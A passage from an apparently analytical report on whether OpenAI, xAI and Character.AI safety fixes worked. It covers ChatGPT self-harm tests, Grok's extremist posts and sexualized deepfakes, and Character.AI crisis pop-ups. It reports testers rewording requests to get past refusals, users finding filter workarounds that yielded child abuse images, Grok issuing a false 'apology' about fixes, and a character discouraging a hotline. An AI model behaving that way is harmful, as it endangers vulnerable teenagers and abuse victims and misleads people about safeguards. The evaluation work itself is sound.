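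The addendum also includes results from older tests, in which another language model checks whether an answer breaks OpenAI's rules. The share of rule-breaking answers fell from 19.5% to 11.0% (a 44% reduction) on requests for self-harm instructions, and from 12.6% to 6.7% (a 47% reduction) on messages that expressed an intent to self-harm. All of OpenAI's measurements show improvement, but the estimated reduction for suicide and self-harm ranges from just under half to about two-thirds, depending on the test.

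### Long conversations

OpenAI had acknowledged before October that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, and Adam Raine's had lasted for months. For the October update, the company built a set of realistic long conversations that were especially likely to make the models fail. It estimated that its latest models stayed "over 95%" reliable in these tests.

OpenAI does not say whether its 95% figure counts replies or whole conversations, so it is hard to know how reassuring it is. If 95% of conversations went well, one in twenty contained a failure. If 95% of replies were acceptable and failures happened independently, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one bad one. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that chance.

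A later update suggests that the problem had not been solved. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes risks that become clear only gradually, such as when someone who expressed despair an hour earlier makes an ordinary-looking request. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to give such signs more weight and added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time.

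In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. If this means that the rate of safe responses rose by half, the earlier rate was at most 67%, since no rate can exceed 100%. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvement was 39%, so by the same reasoning the earlier rate was at most 72%. Yet seven months before, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, which on its own would have suggested that the problem was almost solved. The most likely explanation is that the new tests were harder or looked for different failures, not that the model had become so much worse.

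### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests

The best-known outside tests come from the Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation of technology companies. It was called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until autumn 2026.

CCDH published its first test in August 2025, before the Raine lawsuit. Its researchers set up three accounts as 13-year-olds and gave each a persona and 20 prompts on one topic, either suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, or substance abuse. They then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API (*Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, 2025). They judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful, according to Education Week (2025). The model was GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that its work on the chatbot's responses was ongoing, PBS reported.

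In the second test, published on October 14, 2025, as *The Illusion of AI Safety*, CCDH put 120 prompts on the same subjects to GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53% of them and GPT-4o to 43%. The same figures appear in CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety network. GPT-5 was also more likely to keep a risky conversation going, according to Quinn in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*.

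CCDH blamed a change in how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle risky requests, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). OpenAI had mostly trained earlier models to either answer or refuse such requests. It trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which help with the safe part of a request and leave out the rest. OpenAI says its tests found this method safer and more helpful than refusal-based training. But a model that gives more information could still look worse to a tester who counts any information that enables harm as harmful.

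The October comparison is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's fixes worked, because CCDH published it 11 days after OpenAI released the retrained model and so probably tested the earlier version. CCDH's researchers had used that earlier version in mid-September for a smaller experiment on how OpenAI handles complaints. Posing as a 13-year-old in Dublin, they reported 20 harmful answers through the form OpenAI provides for users in the European Union. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they had received one reply two weeks later, and it did not identify the answer it was about. OpenAI may have acted on reports without answering them, but if it relies on users to find failures, leaving their reports unanswered gives them less reason to keep reporting.

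The third test, *Safety Not Found*, came out in November 2026, after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. This time the researchers used ChatGPT accounts whose birth dates gave an age of 13, one each in the UK, Ireland, the United States and Canada. Of 120 initial prompts on the same three subjects, 41% drew harmful answers, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). The researchers then reworded the requests that had drawn safe answers, and the harmful share rose to 82%.

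The 82% includes prompts that drew harmful answers without any rewording, so it is not the chance that a reworded request succeeds. If it counts each of the 120 prompts once, about 49 drew harmful answers at first and another 49 did so after rewording. Rewording therefore worked on roughly 69% of the 71 or so prompts that ChatGPT had initially handled safely. Extra attempts can only raise such a figure, so it depends on the testers' persistence as well as the model. Still, it shows that ChatGPT often gave harmful answers to reworded versions of requests it had first handled safely, and teenagers can reword their requests too.

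CCDH counted an answer as harmful if it gave encouragement or information that could enable the behavior, or presented the behavior as positive or normal. An answer with such information still counted as harmful if it included a warning or a crisis hotline. This standard is strict but reasonable for a 13-year-old, who may ignore the warning and keep the information.

### Whether harmful answers became less common

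CCDH's figures of 53% in 2025 and 41% in 2026 aren't enough to establish that OpenAI's fixes made ChatGPT somewhat safer, though there may well have been an improvement.

Chance alone could account for the difference. The October 2025 test of GPT-5 had 120 prompts, as did the test in November 2026. A 95% interval gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with two such results. Its margin is

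1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 120 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 120) ≈ 0.125

or 12.5 percentage points on either side of the observed fall of 12 points. The interval therefore runs from roughly minus 1 to 25 points. The harmful-response rate could have fallen by a quarter of all answers, or it could have stayed the same.

The August 2025 test collected 1,200 responses, but they came from only 60 prompts, each asked 20 times. The repeats give a good estimate of how the model answers those 60 prompts, but not of how it answers others. Treating all 1,200 responses as independent gives an interval of 3 to 21 points, which would be evidence of a real fall. If each prompt always drew the same kind of answer, the repeats would add no information, and the interval would be minus 3 to 27 points. The right interval is somewhere between these two, depending on how much the answers to each prompt varied.

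The tests also differed in ways that no interval accounts for. The 1,200 responses came through the programming interface, which has no teenage accounts or parental controls, while the 2026 test used accounts that should have had OpenAI's protections for minors. In the audit described in the previous section, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the programming interface as on the website, although that audit concerned delusions, not self-harm. A lower rate in 2026 could therefore come from the switch from the programming interface to accounts, the new teen settings, a newer model or different prompts.

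CCDH's results for GPT-4o show how much such details can matter. CCDH found 53% of the model's responses harmful in August 2025 and 43% in October. OpenAI's repairs don't explain the drop, since CCDH was testing GPT-4o as the old model to compare with GPT-5. That ten-point drop is nearly as large as the apparent improvement between 2025 and 2026.

The same caution applies to CCDH's claim that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. With 120 prompts for each model, the confidence interval for the ten-point difference runs from about minus 3 to 23 points. Because both models got the same prompts, comparing their responses prompt by prompt would probably narrow the interval.

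### Common Sense Media's before-and-after test

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, had a better opportunity to measure change because its Youth AI Safety Institute happened to be testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and August 2026. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, the researchers ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts. The two rounds totaled more than 4,000 prompts. The institute takes money from technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence (*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, 2026).

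ChatGPT generally avoided the most dangerous failures: giving instructions for suicide or self-harm, helping with eating disorders, and engaging in sexual or romantic roleplay. The institute's clinical reviewers judged much of what it wrote about mental health after the launch to be sound, and sometimes better than before.

It did worse at directing teenagers to help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The researchers compared the answers to these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

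| What ChatGPT's answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as advice to act immediately | 88% | 78% |

The institute's most publicized finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, which corresponds to the 74% in the table. That figure had fallen only three points, and by the same calculation as before, the interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to an 11-point fall. The evidence for a drop in hotline mentions is stronger, with an interval of about 1 to 19 points.

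The average for hotline mentions also combines very different changes across topics. Mentions fell from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most, and from 63% to 3% on depression, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also asked teenagers questions much less often, including whether they were safe at that moment. Virtually every answer to the 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards.

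It is unclear how much ChatGPT for Teens contributed to this. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The institute also did not measure how often its graders agreed. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, as saying that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. That fits the institute's results on friend-like behavior, where many answers were nearly identical before and after, but it fits the crisis answers less well because they had become shorter, harder to read and less urgent.

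OpenAI disputes the assessment. It told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that the tests do not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice, and that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period. That increase could be consistent with the institute's results. Total displays to teenagers could rise because more of them used ChatGPT or because it offered hotlines in more kinds of conversation. The institute saw ChatGPT offer a crisis resource on 27 of 30 prompts about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for one. An increase in the total therefore does not mean that more of the teenagers who needed a hotline saw one. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of high-risk conversations in which a hotline appeared.

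### Whether the alerts and age checks reach teenagers

Parental alerts help only if a family has linked its accounts, OpenAI's systems recognize a crisis, and the message arrives in time. In CCDH's November 2026 test with four linked parents, the Irish account received two alerts, the British account one, and the American and Canadian accounts none. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm. CCDH also criticized the lack of alerts about substance abuse, but OpenAI's announced categories are suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders, so only the missing alerts about eating disorders broke a promise.

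To test how much it takes to trigger an alert, the institute's researchers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent and held conversations of up to an hour with explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No alert arrived. OpenAI responded that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and added this to its help page. That explains some of the failures, but the institute found that other accounts had been linked for longer.

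Alerts may have become faster. Common Sense Media found in October 2025 that they frequently took more than 24 hours. In the summer of 2026 the institute received two alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other came three days after. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, two more arrived within an hour. All four came from accounts on which testers had been discussing sensitive subjects for weeks. The institute suspects that the system responds more to an account's accumulated history than to the severity of a single disclosure, and so would miss a teenager's first disclosure. Four alerts are too few to confirm this suspicion.

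Age prediction is supposed to protect teenagers who sign up as adults. Over seven days, the institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They talked about middle school and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never moved to the teen version. OpenAI says it deliberately looks for several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test was too short to show that age prediction fails. But a 13-year-old could spend those two weeks with only the interim protections, which OpenAI concedes are weaker.

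Unlike the retrained default model, these safeguards therefore have a problem of reach as well as adequacy.

### How OpenAI and its critics can both be accurate

OpenAI's 65% fall in undesired responses is compatible with CCDH's harmful-response rate of 41%, because the first figure measures a change and the second a level. The figures also describe different conversations, since OpenAI looked at what users wrote, while CCDH wrote prompts to find out what ChatGPT could be made to say.

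A made-up example shows how both could be right. Suppose that in 10,000 sensitive conversations, 9,800 users describe their distress and 200 press for something dangerous. Suppose also that a fix cuts the failure rate from 10 to 3% in the first group and from 53 to 41% in the second:

| | Conversations | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users describing distress | 9,800 | 980 | 294 |
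| Users pressing for something dangerous | 200 | 106 | 82 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,086 | 376 |

Failures fall by 65% overall, as OpenAI reported, but a tester who imitates only the second group still gets a harmful answer 41% of the time. Which number matters more depends on how severe the failures are. A slightly cold reply to a lonely user and detailed help with self-harm each count as one failure here, though the help with self-harm could lead to a death.

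The subjects of OpenAI's October figures and CCDH's first test also barely overlap. OpenAI's figures cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. They don't cover eating disorders or substance abuse, which made up two-thirds of CCDH's test. OpenAI could therefore have met all its October targets without changing most of the answers CCDH complained about.

Some outside evidence supports OpenAI's account. Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford laboratory, found in November that ChatGPT and three other chatbots had recently become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. It still judged all four unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support, because they often failed to recognize other conditions.

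The outside testers also disagree with each other. In September 2026 the institute found that ChatGPT generally did not facilitate self-harm or eating disorders, but two months later CCDH reported harmful answers to 41% of its prompts, including half of those about eating disorders. Differences in the prompts and in what counted as harmful are a more likely explanation than a change in the model between the tests, because CCDH counted answers as harmful even when they combined a refusal with some enabling information.

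All of the testers have a stake in the results. OpenAI has lawsuits to defend, and CCDH says its research is helping Oregon's case against the company, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The institute's requests include access to ChatGPT before and after each release and the results of OpenAI's internal safety tests. Early access would let outsiders run the same prompts on the old and new versions at the same time, rather than weeks apart as the institute did. That would make it easier to separate the effect of new teen settings from the effect of other changes to the model.

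## Grok's repeated failures after announced fixes

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers publicly when anyone on the social network X tags its account, so outsiders can count its failures more easily than ChatGPT's. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up a racist conspiracy theory in unrelated conversations. xAI announced new controls, but in July Grok praised Hitler. At the end of the year, it began producing sexualized images of real people, including children, in enormous numbers. Fixes in January 2026 greatly reduced those images on the public account, but Grok kept making them in private chats.

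### The political failures of 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok answered innocuous questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that the country's white people are being systematically exterminated. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, according to Gizmodo. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had offered a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, and had blamed a former OpenAI employee, The Decoder reports.

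xAI restored the previous prompt, a rollback that involved only text. It also promised three lasting safeguards, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, since whoever made the May edit had got around the existing one. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

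Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologized later that week and gave a different kind of explanation. It said the cause was an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which was independent of the underlying language model and had been active for 16 hours, according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had brought in old code that xAI no longer meant to use. This made Grok "susceptible" to the posts of X users, including extremist ones, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. Microsoft's Tay had the same weakness in 2016. xAI also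 said that an unintended action had given Grok extra instructions, one of which told it not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. It removed the old code and said it had "refactored the entire system", meaning that it had reorganized the code, to prevent further abuse, according to Maginative.

### Whether the May measures could have caught the July failure

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders explain the July failure but did little to prevent it. Anyone could read the line about political incorrectness before July 8, but the public had no power to stop the change. If xAI's explanation is right, the worst instructions came from code and may never have appeared in the published prompt. The published line and the old instruction would have encouraged similar replies, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. To separate their effects, xAI would have had to run the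 same X posts through Grok with only one of the changes in place at a time.

The review of prompt changes was a response to one employee acting without permission. xAI called the July instructions unintended but did not blame a rogue employee, so the update may well have gone through the normal process. A reviewer who checks that the right people have approved a change can still miss what forgotten code will do. The review would probably have caught the problem only if it covered the upstream code and tested the bot on real X conversations, including extremist ones.

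Of the announced fixes, round-the-clock monitoring had the best chance of stopping a repeat, because staff can catch harmful posts without knowing their cause. Grok was posting in public under its own name, so people on duty should have been able to notice it praising Hitler. Yet the update stayed active for 16 hours. The team may have reacted faster than that if the worst posts came late in the period. Otherwise, it either missed the posts or could not switch the account off quickly.

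The narrow fix in May, which restored the old prompt, seems to have kept working, but the broader promise of reliability failed within two months. The refactoring in July may not have ended the antisemitic output either. Chan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that the European Commission was pointing to Holocaust denial by Grok in January 2026.

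### How the image abuse began

The most detailed account of the image abuse is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports on an investigation under Canadian privacy law. It describes three ways to use Grok. The public @Grok account replies in threads that everyone can read. Conversations with the chatbot inside X are private unless the user shares a link. Conversations in xAI's standalone app and website are also private by default.

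Grok could edit images through its public account on X from about April 2025. An early warning came in May, when the news site 404 Media reported in a headline that Grok would remove women's clothes in public on X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind nonconsensual intimate images, cites the article. In July xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model that was better at preserving a person's face. In August it added a "spicy" mode for adult content.

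On December 23 and 24, xAI added a button to images on X that let users edit them, including other people's photographs. Interest surged on December 31, after Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The Times used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked some by hand. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

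CCDH, whose tests of ChatGPT appear in the previous section, estimated that there were about three million sexualized images over 11 days. It used a random sample of 20,000 images and counted men and children as well as women. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000, with a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Both groups had to decide what counts as sexualized, and CCDH included people in swimwear. The exact total is therefore uncertain, though the scale is clear.

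### The fixes by date

The first announcements came from Grok itself. On December 28, its account posted an "apology" for an image of two young girls, but Grok had written it at a user's request and xAI had not issued it, according to *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (Ars Technica, 2026). *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Grok then posted that "we" had found lapses in safeguards and were urgently fixing them. A language model can generate such a statement even if no one is working on a fix. *X fails to intervene* (heise online) reports that users could still make the images at noon on January 3, a day after the promise to address the problem.

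The companies' actual changes were as follows:

| Date | Change | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| December 28, 2025 | X starts its crisis protocol; X and xAI begin searching for offending posts | X |
| January 8–9, 2026 | Only paying users can generate images | Public account |
| January 8 | xAI blocks requests for sexualized images of identifiable people | Public account |
| January 14 | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Public account |
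| January 14 | Geographic blocking of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes, where such images are illegal | Public account and chatbot inside X |
| January 14 | xAI extends its January 8 block, according to its submission to the Canadian commissioner | Chatbot inside X, app and website |
| By June 2026 | xAI improves its detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of minors | Not specified |
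| By June 2026 | Only paying users can generate images and videos in the Imagine tab | App and website |

X and xAI differ on where the January 14 measures applied. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's public statement, which mentions the public account and the chatbot inside X but not the app or website. xAI told the Canadian commissioner it had applied the same preventative measures to all three. The retests support X's narrower description, or at least suggest that the measures worked much less well on the private surfaces.

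### What the limit to paying users achieved

The paid-only limit applied to replies from the public account, so a free user who was refused in a public thread could go to another part of the same product. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone app still let people generate pictures without a subscription on the day Grok announced the limit. Horvath reported for NBC News that users could still remove the clothes of nonconsenting people on the app, the website and the Grok tab in X. Hart made the same objection in The Verge, in *No, Grok hasn’t paywalled its deepfake image feature*.

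Payment details might also make abusers easier to identify. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), deepfake expert Henry Ajder said that people can give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that the approach only helps after someone has made the image. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk and whom Grok undressed in images, said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

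According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users are the ones who pay, and if they carried on as before and nobody else subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by about 78%. That would be a large reduction in public abuse, but it would come from excluding users, since the limit did not change what Grok would do for those who remained.

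On January 9, analysts at the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, looked for workarounds. Within 15 minutes they found two that users were already using to create child sexual abuse material, according to the group's *Grok’d*.

### Retests after January 14

Reporters tried the new restrictions almost at once. The Verge found that Grok might refuse a direct request for a bikini but sometimes produced a similar picture when the reporter described the clothing less directly. Peters reported in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people* that sexualized edits were still easy to get. The Verge's test shows that the block was sensitive to wording, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

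According to Diciu, a reporter for the British radio station LBC, Guardian journalists tested Grok's standalone app by turning photographs of real, fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and posted the clips on X. They saw no sign that X moderated the posts. Users could therefore get around the restriction on the public account by making an image privately in the app and uploading it themselves.

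AI Forensics (2026) collected 20,000 images, unfiltered by subject, that Grok's public account generated between December 25 and January 1, before the first changes. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal attire and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. By January 13 and 14, after the changes, the share showing minimal attire had fallen by more than 80%, to below 10%. The number of such images would have fallen by more than that, since the limit to paying users probably also reduced the total number of images.

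The second measurement came before X's announcement on the evening of January 14, or at best overlapped with it. The fall is therefore evidence that the changes of January 8 and 9 had an effect, and perhaps that interest in the trend was waning, but it provides almost no evidence about the later measures. "Minimal attire" is also a rough measure of abuse. It includes beach pictures that people wanted of themselves and leaves out sexualized images of people in more clothing. Conger and colleagues found that after mid-January the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

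On January 19, AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. The overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and the sample included deepfakes of politicians and apparent minors. This shows that serious abuse continued, but it is weaker evidence on whether the fix had any effect, because there is no earlier figure for comparison and xAI permits some adult images of imaginary people.

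Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that when a Euronews reporter asked Grok for a sexual image on January 20, it refused and replied that nobody could reliably generate such images through it any longer. That was one request, and a week later Reuters got sexualized images from Grok two times out of three.

### The Reuters test

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

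| Dates | Requests | Sexualized images | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. Missing context therefore doesn't explain the failures. Across both batches, Grok did not produce a sexualized image 24 times, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. The other times it gave an error message, did not respond or made a picture of somebody else, so some of these results may have been technical failures rather than working safeguards.

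Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in late January came from a change to Grok or from chance. The 95% interval for the 14-point fall, calculated as for CCDH's tests, runs from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 32. This calculation treats each request as independent, so the interval is too narrow if reporters followed up a successful request with another in the same conversation, as happened in one case Reuters described. The first batch began on the day of X's announcement, and some of its requests may have come before the new measures took effect. The second batch is therefore a cleaner retest, and its rate of 67% two weeks after the fix is very high.

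Reuters also found that the public account no longer produced the same flood of sexualized images. Someone who checked only that account could reasonably have concluded that the fix was working, despite its apparent failure in the chatbot.

The reporters sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused them all. These companies' safeguards have other weaknesses, but the comparison shows that technology available at the time could block such requests.

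Weaker protection for men may have raised the Reuters figures. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that in a later test for The Verge, a male reporter uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok removed his clothes free of charge in the app, in the chatbot inside X and on the website. Most of the victims in January had been women. If xAI trained or tuned its filters on those cases, it could have left men with less protection. The published Reuters figures do not separate men from women, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

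### Checks later in 2026

In April, NBC News searched X and found dozens of sexualized images and videos of real people from the previous month (*Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*). Grok had made them for users who had found new tactics, such as combining photographs or turning a still picture into a video. None of the women were naked, and none appeared to be minors. Grok refused or ignored many other requests.

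NBC's count of dozens of images in a month isn't comparable to the Times's figure of 1.8 million in nine days, because NBC counted what its reporters could find with X's search function, while the Times used data on the Grok account's whole output. Still, the decline was plainly large, and NBC also concluded that the volume had fallen significantly. Most of the images NBC found disappeared from X after it showed them to xAI. That helps the people pictured, but it doesn't show whether xAI also blocked the tactics.

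In June, WIRED examined hundreds of public links to creations on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualized, nonconsensual images and videos of celebrities and a politician, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some included full nudity or sexual acts. The website does not show when they were created, so some may have predated the fixes, though a few had surfaced on X only days before. Researchers told WIRED that the filters introduced since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users of deepfake forums were also complaining about the tighter moderation, which suggests it had some effect.

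WIRED also tried similar requests on rival chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused, while Gemini refused one request and fulfilled another, so Grok still differed from its rivals, though less clearly from Gemini.

Neither of these checks measured how often the chatbot gave harmful responses. The test Reuters ran in January is still the closest to a repeatable one, and running it again with the same photographs and requests would show whether the chatbot has improved since.

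### What X and xAI say

xAI answered Reuters and several other news organizations with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies". X and xAI gave fuller answers to the Canadian commissioner. X said in March 2026 that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by approximately half. The commissioner pointed out that X had not said what total it had halved. Half of three million would still be 1.5 million. The claim is also more modest than the fall of over 80% that AI Forensics found, probably because X counted something different.

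xAI gave no figures for the effect of its changes on the app and website. When the commissioner asked how many harmful images of adults and minors the standalone product had generated, xAI said it had no reliable method for producing such a breakdown. Without one, the company can't tell how much of the abuse has stopped and how much has moved from public threads to private conversations. Moving it does reduce some of the harm, since strangers no longer see the picture under the victim's own post, but users can still download an image and share it elsewhere.

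The companies also told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the safeguards by using innocent-looking words. That explanation fits what NBC saw in April better than what happened in December and early January, when AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough. Some users may have disguised their requests, but most apparently didn't need to.

The commissioner concluded in June that the companies had not demonstrated that their safeguards were effective. The companies disagreed with the findings and declined to suspend Grok Imagine, but agreed to provide quarterly reports with statistics and an annual independent audit covering all three surfaces. In a Dutch court in March, xAI had argued that it could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalized for the actions of malicious users. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, xAI, now part of SpaceX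 and called SpaceXSI, again blamed users and called for their prosecution, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026).

xAI is right that no filter will stop every determined user. But this is a poor explanation for a failure rate of 67% on requests that openly mentioned the lack of consent.

### One recurrence or separate faults

The political posts and the sexualized images are separate faults. They harmed people in different ways, and removing old code in July could not have stopped Grok from editing photographs in December. If the images counted as a recurrence of the Hitler posts, almost any later failure by the same company would count as one too.

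The May and July 2025 incidents are harder to separate. xAI attributed the first to an unauthorized edit and the second to a faulty update. But both times, new instructions made the same public account spread extremist claims, and xAI had presented its May measures as a way to make Grok more reliable in general. It seems fair to judge those measures by that wider aim, which would make the July incident a recurrence of the same harm with a different cause.

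In the second series, the harm clearly returned under new wording on the public account. On the app and website, it may never have stopped, which would mean the fix didn't reach them.

The two series of failures may still share a weakness in how xAI releases changes. In July, xAI stressed that the fault lay outside the language model, in the code that connected Grok to X. Before the image abuse, it had not separately assessed the privacy risks of Grok's public account, which it regarded as just another way to reach existing services. Yet posting an edited photograph under a woman's own post harms her in a way that a private chat does not. In both cases the danger came partly from how Grok was connected to X, and a test of the model alone could have missed it.

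The states' lawsuits suggest another common cause, the company's desire for a chatbot with fewer limits. Virginia's attorney general called the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", and New Mexico's suit alleges that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). These are allegations, and xAI's rules already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. But allowing some sexual images does make the fix technically harder. A company that bans them all can block a request without knowing who is in the picture. Musk has said that Grok should allow some nudity of imaginary adults, so its filters have to distinguish real people from imaginary ones and adults from children, and a mistake in either can let an abusive image through.

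## Character.AI's restrictions on minors

Character.AI went further than OpenAI or xAI in restricting its product. In November 2025, after a year of smaller fixes that had left serious gaps, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company adopted this restriction voluntarily and is now selling the app in bankruptcy, so the new owner could bring these chats back.

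Character.AI lets people create chatbots with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to. The company used to say the platform was safe for children aged 13 and over. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued it over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that year at age 14. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026). The parties settled, so no jury ruled on her claims.

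### Crisis pop-ups and character removals

Character.AI offered its condolences on October 23, 2024, and described its first changes. Keywords related to suicide or self-harm would trigger a pop-up directing the user to a hotline, and the system would get better at removing inappropriate content, especially for minors, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. Less than a month later, the company published a "roadmap" in which it promised a separate model for under-18s, a clearer reminder that the chats were not real, and a notification after an hour of use, but it gave no firm dates.

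Reporters at the news site Futurism tested the pop-up on several suicide-themed characters. It rarely appeared, even when they declared suicidal intent explicitly and urgently, and little had changed weeks later, according to Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*. Futurism gave no counts, but explicit statements of intent are the easiest for a keyword detector to catch, and a detector that often misses them is unlikely to catch hints. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026), Harrison Dupré recalls another Futurism conversation, in which a character discouraged the reporters from contacting a hotline after they said they wanted human help.

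The company also seemed to have cracked down on the word "suicide" in character profiles, but the reporters could still resume or start conversations with some of the suicide-themed characters. Characters that claimed expertise in "crisis intervention" also remained, and some opened with a suicidal scenario. Screening profiles misses such characters because it doesn't check what they write in conversation. The problem was different with "Your Uncle", a character whose profile openly described sexual aggression. It was still live after Futurism reported it to the company, and had more than 80,000 conversations.

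### The teenage model and reports for parents

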